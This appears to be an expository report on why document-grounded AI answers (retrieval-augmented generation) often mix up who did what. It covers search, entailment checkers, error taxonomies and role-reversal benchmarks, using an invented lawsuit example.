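# Why grounding in supplied documents fails for claims about who did what

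## What grounding an answer in documents promises

Grounding is the practice of having an AI language model answer from supplied documents instead of from memory. A model learns a great deal about the world during training, but this learned knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, stops growing when training ends. It doesn't include a law firm's private files or last week's news, and readers have no page to check answers drawn from it against. So developers give the model documents along with the question and instruct it to stay within them.

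The usual way to ground an answer in documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a model to answer from. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, credit three research systems of 2020 with making the idea popular. By November 2025 Google was offering RAG as a ready-made service, and in *Introducing the File Search Tool in Gemini API* it promised responses that are "more accurate, relevant and verifiable". Verifiability is much of the appeal, because anyone who doubts an answer can check the source.

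How far that appeal is justified may depend on the kind of claim. Suppose a collection of news reports contains this sentence:

> Harlow sued Brent after Brent's auditor, Okoye, told the regulator about missing funds.

A user might ask about a lawsuit and be told by the system that Brent sued Harlow. Both names and the verb come from the source, but the answer is wrong about who sued whom. This is a role error, a claim that gives one participant in an event the role that another has in the source. Role errors come in several kinds.

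### From a collection of documents to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system splits every document into passages, called chunks. Their length is measured in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The default in OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* is 800 tokens per passage, with an overlap of 400 tokens between consecutive passages. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) used 300 tokens with an overlap of 50 in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*. Passages overlap because a cut can separate a sentence from the context needed to understand it. If the report about Harlow continues "She had found the gap in March", a passage that starts with that sentence leaves out the earlier text that identifies her as Okoye.

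Next, an embedding model (a neural network built for this one job) turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings should end up with similar lists. When a question arrives the system turns it into a vector as well and, as Google explains in its documentation, looks for the passages most similar to it. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *d*:

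cos θ = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the score, so two vectors that point the same way score 1 and two at right angles score 0. Van Duijn and colleagues trace this geometry to a 1975 paper on document search, when a vector's entries were weighted word counts. Now a neural network learns the entries.

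OpenAI illustrates the gain over keyword search with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" shares only the word "the" with the question. In the company's table, it has a keyword similarity of 0% but a cosine similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating moon cake has a keyword similarity of 40% but a cosine similarity of only 28%.

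Keyword search remains useful for exact strings such as reference numbers, and van Duijn and colleagues recommend running both kinds of search and then reranking the results. A reranker processes the question and the passage together, whereas the embedding model processed them separately. Reranking is more accurate but slower, so engineers apply it only to a shortlist. The textbook suggests reranking the top hundred passages and sending six to twelve of them to the model. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for a tool that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, describes much the same sequence, in which the model receives up to 20 passages by default. That tool also rewrote the user's question before searching and split complicated questions into several searches.

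The model then writes an answer from the selected passages, the question and usually an instruction about how to use them. Elchafei and colleagues distinguish a strict mode, in which the model must answer from the evidence alone or return "NO_ANSWER", from a soft mode, in which it may also use learned knowledge. Someone who wants to check answers against documents needs the strict mode. Newer "agentic" systems loosen the fixed order of steps by letting the model write its own queries and search again if the first results are poor, but they still end by writing an answer from retrieved text.

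Finally, grounded answers can include citations. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, describes a system that usually cites whole sentences. Software splits the document into sentences, and the model attaches to its claims pointers to the sentences that support them. If the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the answer "the grass is green" comes with a pointer to characters 0 to 20. The software extracts the quoted text directly from the document, so the model can't introduce errors into the quotation. Anthropic presented the feature as a way to minimize hallucinations, or content that a model produces without a basis.

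Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees "valid pointers to the provided documents". A pointer is valid if the cited sentence exists at that place, so the answer "Brent sued Harlow" could have a valid pointer to the sentence "Harlow sued Brent". Anthropic also describes the cited passages as supporting each claim, which is a stronger statement that exact copying cannot guarantee.

Each stage works only with what the previous stage passed on. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline with the stages common in industry (splitting, search, reranking, writing) and point out that early errors lead to later ones. If the search misses the Harlow sentence, the reranker can't promote it for the model to cite.

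### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is faithful if it contains only what the supplied documents support, whether or not the documents are true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test for this by asking whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is a passage and *s* is a claim. The test allows some inference. In their example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, although the passage doesn't mention his age.

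It also requires the assessor to work out the full statement a sentence stands for before testing it, which matters a good deal for claims about who did what. The assessor cannot test "He was 25 years old" without first adding Harrison's name and the album, or compare "the company then sued" with the source without first settling which company that is.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately set aside whether a statement is true. They take the source as the reference and leave its quality to a separate evaluation. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction. It defines faithful content as content that neither contradicts the given knowledge nor goes beyond what a reader can verify from it, and factual content as content that does not conflict with established knowledge of the world. "Hallucination" can mean either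 kind of failure, so *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a faithfulness hallucination in which an article reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary says the FDA rejected it.

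That summary is both unfaithful and false, as often happens, but a summary can be one without the other. Suppose the reporter mixed up the parties and Brent was in fact the one who sued. "Harlow sued Brent" would then be faithful but false, while "Brent sued Harlow" would be true but unfaithful. A test that checked only for truth would accept the unfaithful answer, even though it cannot have come from the document. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) treats a similar case as suspect, because a model that answers correctly when the supplied text lacks the necessary information may be using learned knowledge. A reader who checks the source for such an answer will not find the claim there. When grounding works, it makes answers faithful to the documents, but it makes them true only to the extent that the documents are.

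### Entailment models and model judges

Comparing every claim with its source by hand is slow, and developers have two main tools for automating the comparison.

An entailment model is trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The order of the texts matters. In an example from *Focus On Facts* (2026), "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one because it doesn't mention the shirt. To check an answer, the developer enters the source passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The model returns probabilities for three labels: entailment, contradiction, and neutral (the premise doesn't settle the claim). *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answers with sources, counts a statement as grounded only if the label is entailment. Elchafei and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction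 from the probability of entailment to get a score between −1 and 1. Entailment models can be small. The one in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has 435 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory.

A model judge is a general language model that a developer asks, in ordinary words, to grade another model's answer against the source. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reproduces one judge's complete instructions. The judge receives a document and one sentence from a summary of it, and must count the sentence as faithful only if the document directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. Paraphrase is acceptable, doubtful cases count as unfaithful, and the reply is a 0 or a 1. The judges in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) grade whole responses and label a response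 "not accurate" if it contains even one unsupported claim. That benchmark uses two judges from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because models tend to favour their own outputs. It also marks down responses that are faithful but too vague to be useful, since a system could otherwise score highly by saying almost nothing.

The Harlow sentence shows what both tools have to get right. "Okoye told the regulator about missing funds" follows from it. "Harlow sued because Okoye went to the regulator" does not, because "after" gives the order of events but not their cause, so the right label is neutral. "Brent sued Harlow" is harder to label. Most readers would call it a contradiction, but on a strict reading it is neutral, because two parties can sue each other. The source doesn't support the claim on either reading, so a sound check should reject it.

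Long documents bring further choices. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes comparing a claim with the whole reference text at once, or with each sentence separately. In the second case one can let any contradicting sentence sink the claim, or take an average over all the sentences that bear on it. To turn many verdicts into a score for a system, van Duijn and colleagues use a plain proportion:

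Faithfulness = (number of outputs that the context entails) / (total number of outputs)

A score like this describes a system across a set of test answers. If a system scores 95%, a reader cannot tell from the score whether a particular answer belongs to the other 5%. The same tools can also check individual answers before readers see them.

### Five premises

When a grounded system answers, with a citation, that Harlow sued Brent, someone who believes it for that reason is relying on a chain of reasoning with five premises, which people seldom write out in full.

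1. **The system retrieves the right passage.** The passage that reaches the model has to be the one that reports this lawsuit, with enough text around it to show who the parties are. A passage that merely mentions Harlow and Brent will not do.
2. **The model reads from the passage who did what.** It has to connect Harlow with suing, Brent with being sued, and Okoye with telling the regulator.
3. **The model follows the passage where it contradicts what the model learned in training.** If the training text was full of stories in which Brent sues other people, the answer must still have Harlow as the one who sues.
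4. **The cited passage is about the party named in the claim.** There may be two Harlows in the collection, and a real sentence about one of them is no evidence about the other.
5. **A score or check reveals any failure of the other four.** Someone learns of the error, ideally before a reader acts on it.

The first four describe how a faithful answer comes about, and all four have to hold. If each held in 95 of 100 answers and failed independently of the others, all four would hold in about 81. The figures are invented, and the independence is doubtful because a passage that has lost a name is both harder to find and harder to read. But they show how a system with no obviously weak part could still go wrong fairly often.

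The fifth premise concerns the check on the model's answers. If the check never missed a role error, it would make up for any weakness in the other four premises, though it would withhold some answers. But if it misses the same errors that the model makes, it makes people more confident in the answers without making the answers safer. It therefore matters whether entailment models and model judges are sensitive to roles in particular, not only whether they detect unsupported content in general.

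The report first covers what a claim about who did what contains, then the evidence on each premise in the order listed.

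## What a claim about who did what contains, and how it goes wrong

The claim that Harlow sued Brent consists of a predicate, which is the action or relation, and participants in a fixed order. In logical notation it is

sued(Harlow, Brent)

with the plaintiff in the first position and the defendant in the second. More generally, a claim about who did what has the form

*p*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

where *p* is the predicate and each position stands for one role. A document supports the claim only if a reader can conclude from it that an event of type *p* took place with *x*₁ in the first role, *x*₂ in the second, and so on. The rest of the Harlow sentence breaks down in the same way, into told(Okoye, the regulator, missing funds) and auditor-of(Okoye, Brent), plus a link that puts the telling before the suing.

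Linguists call a structure like this a semantic frame. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) describes a frame as a predicate with a list of participants, and separates the participants essential to its meaning from additional details such as time and place. An answer with the wrong date for the lawsuit is still wrong, but the error doesn't affect its claim about who sued whom.

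### The same words in a different order

Exchanging the two names gives sued(Brent, Harlow). Both claims use the same words, {Harlow, sued, Brent}, so a check that only tests whether each name and verb occurs in the source will accept the wrong one. It will also accept other wrong claims, because the Harlow sentence mentions four parties who could sue or be sued (Harlow, Brent, Okoye and the regulator). That makes 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs for the verb "sued", of which the source supports one.

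The order of participants in the notation may differ from their order in the sentence. Linguists call the participant who acts the agent and the one affected the patient. Harlow is the agent and Brent the patient in both "Harlow sued Brent" and "Brent was sued by Harlow", although the grammatical subject changes. "Harlow's lawsuit against Brent" expresses the same roles without a verb. Anyone comparing an answer with a source therefore has to work out the roles from the grammar, because neither the words nor their order alone is enough to identify them.

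ROUGE, an older family of scores, compares a summary with a reference text by counting shared words, so it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "Harlow sued Brent", the wrong answer "Brent sued Harlow" contains the same three words and gets a perfect 1 from the version that counts single words. The correct answer "Brent was sued by Harlow" also contains all three, but it gets only 0.75 because its other two words don't match. Pagnoni and colleagues tested ROUGE-L, a version that takes some account of word order, against human judgements, and it failed to detect errors in predicates and their participants.

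For some predicates, the order of the names doesn't matter. If Harlow met Brent, then Brent met Harlow. Other predicates come in pairs that describe the same event with the names reversed, such as lent(Harlow, Brent) and borrowed(Brent, Harlow). If the source says that Harlow lent money to Brent and an answer says that Harlow borrowed money from Brent, the names stay in the same order, but the changed verb swaps lender and borrower.

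### Five wrong claims from one sentence

The Harlow sentence can go wrong in at least five ways that matter here.

| Kind of error | Wrong claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Role swap | Brent sued Harlow. | Plaintiff and defendant exchange parts. |
| Wrong entity | Okoye sued Brent. | Okoye takes Harlow's part in the lawsuit. |
| Wrong speaker | Harlow told the regulator about missing funds. | Harlow takes Okoye's part as the source of the information. |
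| Changed action | Harlow settled with Brent. | The parties stay in place, but the source reports no settlement. |
| Witness turned wrongdoer | Okoye took the missing funds. | The person who reported the problem becomes its cause. |

A role swap needs two participants in the same event, while a wrong-entity error needs only one misplaced participant, who may come from the same sentence, another passage or outside the documents. The wrong-speaker claim is a type of wrong-entity error worth separating because readers often believe a statement because of who made it. They are more likely to believe an auditor who reports missing funds than someone who reports the same thing while suing the company.

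A changed action isn't strictly a role error, since nobody has taken anybody else's part. The table includes it because the two errors are hard to separate. For example, changing "lent to" to "borrowed from" also swaps the lender and the borrower.

The claim that Okoye took the funds is also hard to classify. The Harlow sentence doesn't mention a theft, so the claim attaches a real name to an invented event. If the report also said that Brent's treasurer had taken the money, the same claim would be a plain role error, with Okoye in the treasurer's place. Either way, a person who alerted the regulator is accused of a crime, and every name in the accusation comes from the source.

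### Hard cases

To classify a wrong claim, one has to identify the individual each name and pronoun refers to, find the corresponding event in the source, and compare who fills each position in the claim and in the source. Most disputes are about whom a name or pronoun refers to.

Suppose the collection mentions two people called Harlow, and only one of them sued Brent. A user asks about the other and gets the answer "Harlow sued Brent". The answer matches the source word for word but is still a wrong-entity error. The error is visible in the notation only if each person has a separate label, as in sued(Harlow₁, Brent) and sued(Harlow₂, Brent).

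Pronouns create the same difficulty inside the answer. "Okoye spoke to Harlow before she sued Brent" is right if "she" means Harlow and wrong if it means Okoye. Pagnoni and colleagues put pronoun errors in a separate category, which includes pronouns that refer to nobody in the summary. People often miss these errors. When two of the three annotators marked a pronoun or reference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 69.7% of cases. The annotators had read the article, so they probably filled in the missing person without realising it.

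Whether a claim identifies the right company can depend on how precisely it needs to distinguish a parent from its subsidiary. If Harlow sued Brent Shipping, "Harlow sued Brent Holdings" is a wrong-entity error even if one company owns the other, because they are different legal persons. "Harlow sued Brent" might be acceptable in conversation, but it would be a poor answer for a lawyer who wants to know which company could owe damages.

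A claim that names only some of the participants in a joint action isn't always wrong. If Harlow and Meyer sued Brent, then Harlow sued Brent, and an entailment model should accept the shorter claim. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) is stricter because its "subject object error" covers deleting a participant as well as adding or substituting one. The stricter rule works better for predicates that apply to the participants as a group. For example, "Harlow and Meyer together own 60% of Brent" doesn't support the claim that Harlow owns 60%.

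Reported speech puts one claim inside another. Suppose the source contains

alleged(Harlow, hid(Brent, losses))

and the answer is that Brent hid losses. Brent has moved from accused to culprit, although no two participants have changed places; what is missing is Harlow's part as the accuser. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, call this "viewpoint distortion" and found it in 20.8% of 192 summaries that the model Llama 3.3 70B wrote of conversations between people and AI assistants. In one illustration the assistant says it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that it began to do so, though the summariser has no way of knowing whether it did. Ramnath and colleagues leave viewpoint distortion out of their hallucination total because they consider it acceptable when little is at stake. An allegation of fraud would be another matter, and for claims about wrongdoing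 it seems safest to count the lost speaker as an error.

### Where published taxonomies put a role swap

Researchers have categorized language models' mistakes in many ways. Most of these schemes have no separate category for a role swap, and they differ in which category they put it under.

In FRANK, an early and influential collection of annotated summaries built by Pagnoni and colleagues, three annotators judged each sentence of 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles and assigned any error to one of seven categories. If the FDA approved an Ebola vaccine, a summary in which it rejected the vaccine has a predicate error, and one in which it approved a COVID-19 vaccine instead has an entity error. Entity errors also include "directionality errors where the elements are interchanged", which the paper compares to a swap of agent and patient. If Harlow sued Brent in the source, "Brent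 sued Harlow" and "Okoye sued Brent" therefore receive the same label, as does a claim that gives the right participant a wrong attribute.

Leung and colleagues classify the errors of RAG systems by the pipeline stage that caused them. Eight of their sixteen types belong to the writing stage: failure to abstain, fabricated content, over-reliance on learned knowledge, incomplete answers, misinterpretation, answers that miss the question, wrong chronology and numerical errors. A role swap made while reading the right passage would be a misinterpretation, which they define as misusing or misrepresenting retrieved content. In their example, a system was asked for the sentences of two defendants. It correctly reported that M. Ward received four years, but for Q. Ruiz, who received five, it gave only a right to appeal within 30 days. If it had swapped the two prison terms, that error would also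 have been labelled a misinterpretation.

Classifying errors by cause can also put identical answers in different categories. The answer "Brent sued Harlow" is one type of error if the system missed a passage, another if it relied on learned knowledge, and a third if it misread the text. These categories help an engineer decide what to repair, but they don't show how often the system reverses the parties.

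The term "misattribution", from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), sounds closer. The paper's benchmark, HaluCheck, defines it as an error in which attributes, relations or events associated with entity A are incorrectly transferred to entity B. That is nearly the definition of a wrong-entity error. A role swap also fits, as two transfers in which Brent takes Harlow's role as plaintiff and Harlow takes Brent's as defendant. But the definition doesn't distinguish one transfer from two, and most of the examples replace a detail with something from outside the passage. In one, an Israeli music duo based in Tel Aviv becomes a Norwegian duo based in Reykjavik.

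Another reason not to treat HaluCheck's text results as evidence about grounding is that the text task measures factuality. The model under test receives a passage without a source document and has to compare it with real-world facts. In some runs it also receives web search results. A model can use facts about where the duo comes from to spot the error, but those facts would not help it with Harlow and Brent, whom it could check only against the supplied report. A model could therefore do well on the task and still misread supplied documents.

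HaluCheck's other half does test faithfulness to a context, which is the record of an AI agent's conversation and its use of software tools. Its "tool-use hallucination" class includes calls in which the agent "misplaces arguments". A call such as search_flight(London, Paris) has the same form as sued(Harlow, Brent), so reversing the origin and destination is exactly a role swap. But the class also includes invented tools and parameters, so it too mixes role swaps with other errors.

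*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) labels an error according to what the checker compares the answer with. A swap that conflicts with a supplied document falls under "contradiction with input content", one of eleven categories, which also covers every other kind of contradiction with the input. *HAD* explicitly mentions confusion between individuals only under "factual inference error", which concerns established knowledge of the world. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written peer reviews, has nine broad categories, including "entity", "false concatenation" and "attribution failure". Judging by the names alone, a swap could fit any of those three.

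Work on summarising conversations comes closest to treating errors about who did what as a separate category, probably because people in a conversation constantly refer to themselves and each other as "I" and "you". *Multi-View Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Conversational Structure for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (2020) listed summaries that associate a person's actions or locations with the wrong speaker. In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) illustrate their "wrong reference error" with a pure role swap, in which Mohit asked Darlene about a test but the summary says Darlene asked Mohit. Their category also includes wrong pronouns, but errors about things, such as "Tara raised her spoon" instead of "her glass", go in a different category. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) also combines wrong pronouns with statements and actions assigned to the wrong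 participant.

Ramnath and colleagues do mention swaps in their definition of "speaker misattribution", which applies when a summary swaps or misreferences the speakers, for example by reporting that the assistant found a recipe yummy when the human had said so. The category covers only the people talking. If one of them says that Harlow sued Brent and the summary reverses the parties, the error would have to go under "wrong linking", which covers items from the conversation that are joined incorrectly, or under "changed meaning". The example of wrong linking is a recipe with roasted beets and potato salad that becomes one with "roasted potato and beet salad", which swaps ingredients rather than people.

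### Why the published counts cannot settle how common role swaps are

Entity errors were the largest category in FRANK, at 36% in the breakdown across all models. The annotators did not divide the category further, so role swaps could make up most of that figure or almost none of it. Role swaps could also exceed 36% overall, since a swap that involves a misleading pronoun belongs in the pronoun category. The categories are also less reliable than the verdict of right or wrong. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators reached 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual, but only 0.39 on the type of error in sentences that all three considered wrong. The summaries come from models of 2021 and earlier, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to current systems even if the categories were finer.

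The counts from Leung and colleagues have a similar weakness. Misinterpretation accounted for 178 of 832 errors on a set of English questions about finance, law and medicine, and for 607 of 1,222 on questions about Wikipedia articles. When the researchers changed how their system split documents and gave the model more passages, total errors on the first set fell from 832 to 534, but misinterpretations fell only from 178 to 164. Better search evidently didn't fix most of the misreading, at least with the small 2024 model that wrote the answers. It is unknown how much of that misreading concerned roles. A language model classified the errors, and its choice of error type matched that of human annotators only 40.3% of the time.

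Broad categories can also hide failures in tests of automatic checkers. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 entity errors, of which 50 are role swaps. A checker that missed all the swaps but caught all the other errors would score 95% on the category. Many evaluations are even coarser. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) used FRANK to test models that judge faithfulness, and scored them only on whether they told faithful text from unfaithful. The best model's success rates on the two kinds of text averaged 86.8% on the English version. That is a good result for a fairly small model, but its success rate on role swaps could be almost anything.

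To count role swaps properly, annotators would need to write out the event in the source and the event in the answer, each as a predicate with its participants. An error is a role swap if the predicate and participants match but the participants are in a different order, unless the predicate is symmetrical, such as "met". Annotators could apply this test to the errors already in FRANK.

Alternatively, researchers can make the swaps themselves, so that they know how many there are. Tang and colleagues did something similar for training. They randomly swapped nouns in correct summaries and taught their model to tell the altered summaries from the originals. Random swaps have a drawback as a test, because they would also turn "Tara raised her glass" into "Glass raised her Tara", which a checker can reject without looking at the source. Test cases are useful when both versions are plausible,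 for example when either of two companies could have sued the other.

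## Whether search returns the passage with the right roles

A grounded system depends on search to find the passage that reports the lawsuit. Search by meaning gives each passage a single vector, which has to represent the topic, the people and what each of them did. Two passages with the same topic and people tend to get similar vectors, even if the people have swapped roles.

### Similar vectors for opposite claims

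The following numbers are invented. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, and nobody can put a simple label on each entry. But suppose that each entry measured one thing, and that the collection reported two lawsuits between the same two parties, one filed by each.

| Text | Harlow | Lawsuit | Brent | Direction | Missing funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: the lawsuit that Harlow brought against Brent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
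| Passage A: Harlow sued Brent after Brent's auditor, Okoye, told the regulator about missing funds. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Passage B: Brent sued Harlow. | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The cosine similarity between the query and passage A is 3.09 / (√3.09 × √4.09) ≈ 0.87. For passage B it is 2.91 / 3.09 ≈ 0.94, so the search ranks the wrong lawsuit first. The vectors record the direction, but that entry is small beside the three that both passages share. Mentioning the missing funds lowers passage A's score more than reversing the parties lowers passage B's.

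Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* that the geometry of search vectors makes it hard to avoid mixing up who did what. A useful search vector has to lie close to the vectors of other texts about the same things. Building on a proof by Kang and colleagues about models that match images with text, they conclude that the best vector for a combination is then roughly the sum of the vectors of its parts, rescaled to length 1. Changing the order of the parts doesn't change the sum, so "the dog bit the man" ends up near "the man bit the dog".

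They also tried to fix the problem by training four small embedding models on ordinary search examples, then training fresh copies on a mixture in which about a fifth of the examples were near-misses, such as reversed roles and added negations. On a general search benchmark, the copies trained on the mixture scored 8–9% lower for three of the models and 40% lower for the fourth. They separated negations better, but the gain for reversed roles was less clear. A typical training run took about four minutes, so the drop in search scores may be due more to the short training than to a firm limit.

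### SwitchIR

SwitchIR, a benchmark from November 2026, is the most direct test of roles in search. Wu and Zhang (2026), in *When Direction Matters*, keep the query and two candidate passages fixed and change only an instruction about which passage to prefer. In one example, the first instruction is to prefer an account in which late courier handoffs caused customer refund requests at an online retailer, and the second is to prefer one in which the refund requests caused the late handoffs. Each passage reports one of these directions. The benchmark covers six kinds of relation, including who acted on whom and who gave something to whom.

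Two easier categories serve as controls. In the first, the instruction changes a visible attribute, for example from teen users to adult users. In the second, the instruction keeps the same words but swaps what to include and what to exclude, such as pricing information and safety warnings. If a retriever fails only when the relation is reversed, it can evidently follow instructions, so the failure comes from how it handles roles.

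Each direction comes in two wordings, which makes four decisions per pair of passages. The strictest score counts a pair only if all four are right, which random guessing would achieve for 6.3% of pairs. Templates were used to write 600 of the reversal pairs. Another 100 read more naturally, and a language model helped to write these before the researchers checked them by hand. The table gives the results for reversed relations. Its first score column covers one wording per direction, so chance there is 50%.

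| System | Single decisions right (template) | All four right (template) | All four right (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 49.3% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 51.6% | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 56.1% | 2.0% | 12% |
| E5-Mistral | 57.2% | 4.5% | 12% |
| GritLM | 58.6% | 3.2% | 18% |
| Promptriever | 52.5% | 0% | 1% |
| BGE-M3-ColBERT | 53.2% | 0.3% | 4% |
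| Qwen3 reranker 0.6B | 65.8% | 10.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 reranker 4B | 80.5% | 29.2% | 47% |

BM25 gets zero on the template pairs because ties count as errors. The seven neural retrievers between BM25 and the rerankers average 1.5% on the template pairs and 8.4% on the natural ones, compared with 92.3% and 67.9% for the include-and-exclude control. All seven do worse than random guessing on the template pairs because they often rank the same passage first whichever direction the instruction specifies, which gets half of the four decisions right but almost never all of them.

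Wu and Zhang express this as a simple condition. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the query vectors for the two directions and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the vectors of the matching passages, all of length 1. Then define

*b* = ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂) · (*y*₁ − *y*₂)

*r* = ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂) · (*y*₁ − *y*₂)

Here *b* is the score advantage one passage has regardless of direction, and *r* is how far changing the instruction moves the scores toward the right passage. The right passage's margin is *r* + *b* in one direction and *r* − *b* in the other, so both rankings are correct only if *r* > |*b*|. For example, if *b* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.03, the margins are 0.08 and −0.02, so the second ranking is wrong.

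Wu and Zhang analysed four retrievers this way, and *r* was large enough in only 13.5–32.5% of the natural cases. In another 45.5–58.5% it had the right sign but was too small, which they call the main way retrievers fail. This describes the natural passages well but is less accurate for the template passages, where *r* was large enough in 14.2–25.5% of cases and had the right sign but was too small in 28.8–36.9%. In the remaining template cases, at least 37.6% for every retriever, the new instruction moved the scores the wrong way or not at all.

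Training can help a good deal, at least in larger models. Wu and Zhang trained the 4B embedding model on five kinds of relation and tested it on the sixth. On average, it got all four decisions right for 92.5% of template pairs and 70.1% of natural ones, and it did so for 97.5% of natural pairs about who acted on whom. The 0.6B model averaged only 35.7% and 13.5%. So a single vector can represent roles much better than it usually does. But these scores measure only direction, not general search quality, which the larger model might also lose, as the small models of Ralev and colleagues did.

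SwitchIR probably overstates the harm to a complete RAG system. Such a system gives the model a shortlist of passages, and if both lawsuits are on it, their order matters little. Many collections also report only one lawsuit between two parties. The risk is greatest when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, as companies do when they sue, lend to or bid for one another, because passages with the wrong roles can then fill the shortlist.

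### Familiar answers and superficial matches

Search can also return a passage about a different relation altogether. Embedding models start out as language models, so they bring learned knowledge to the search. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether this knowledge draws a search towards passages that contain the expected answer. One of their questions asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy, which is India. They offered each retriever two sentences:

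- Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria.
- Mukul Roy died in India.

The first sentence is false, but it is the only one about citizenship, so a retriever that matched the relation in the question would always rank it first. Eight retrievers instead ranked the sentence with the familiar answer and the wrong relation higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of 1,000 such pairs. Qwen3-Embedding 8B had the highest rate, which rose to 75.0% in the half of the pairs where the model's prior for the familiar answer was strongest.

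These rates don't apply to ordinary searches, because the researchers used template sentences and kept only questions for which the model already favoured the familiar answer. The rate also varied with the relation. For the 8B model, it was 0% for questions about diplomatic relations but 97.5% for questions about employers, where the wrong sentence could state, for example, that the person was a member of the organisation. Some of the failures therefore involved sentences close in meaning to the right one. Even so, learned knowledge can evidently affect an answer before the model that writes it has seen any passage. If a company is famous for suing its rivals, a search for the one case in which a rival sued it may well return the wrong passage.

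Retrievers also give higher scores for features that have little to do with whether a passage answers the question. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of a document at a time and found that retrievers scored documents higher when they were short, had the answer near the beginning, repeated names or matched the question's spelling exactly. A question about "Gomez" matched a document about "Gomes" poorly.

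They then combined several of these features in a pair of documents. One repeated the name from the question but lacked the answer, while the other contained the answer between unrelated sentences. Each of the eight retrievers chose the document with the answer in at most 8% of cases. Few real documents are so badly arranged, and several of the retrievers are now old. But an action often appears in the middle of a report, after the writer has switched from a full name to "she" or "the company". A passage that introduces Harlow by name can then outrank the one that reports what she did.

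### When splitting removes the subject

Using a pronoun in place of a name hurts search more when splitting has separated the pronoun from the name. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) gives the example "He became emperor in 1804", which is hard to find with a question about Napoleon if the vector represents that sentence alone.

The paper's benchmark, ConTEB, measures the effect with articles about footballers. A language model removed the player's name from every passage after the first in each article, while the questions all kept it. The researchers scored each system from 0 to 100, with higher scores for placing the right passage nearer the top of the first ten results. A standard embedding model scored 19.1. It scored 54.6 with late chunking, in which the model reads the whole document before producing a vector for each passage, and 63.9 after further training for this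 purpose.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues raised the football score to 71.5 in *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (November 2026). They also found that the earlier trained method failed to rank the right passage first for 6,976 of 19,974 questions across the benchmark. In 82% of those failures, another passage from the same document scored higher. One question was how many goals Gonçalo Ramos scored in a youth competition in 2019–20. The earlier method ranked the right passage 80th, well below one about "[he]" and his goals in 2022–23. Adding the document's context helps to identify the person but makes all the passages about that person more alike, so the search can still pick a passage about the wrong action.

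ConTEB removes names deliberately, so it shows how bad the loss can be, not how often it happens. Tests on ordinary documents find smaller effects. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) compared ways of preserving context in Wikipedia articles and research papers. Cutting at section boundaries and adding the real headings beat fixed-length passages with model-written introductions by only 0.022 and 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the benefit came from where they cut the text. The real headings beat placebo headings from unrelated documents by 0.010 and 0.016.

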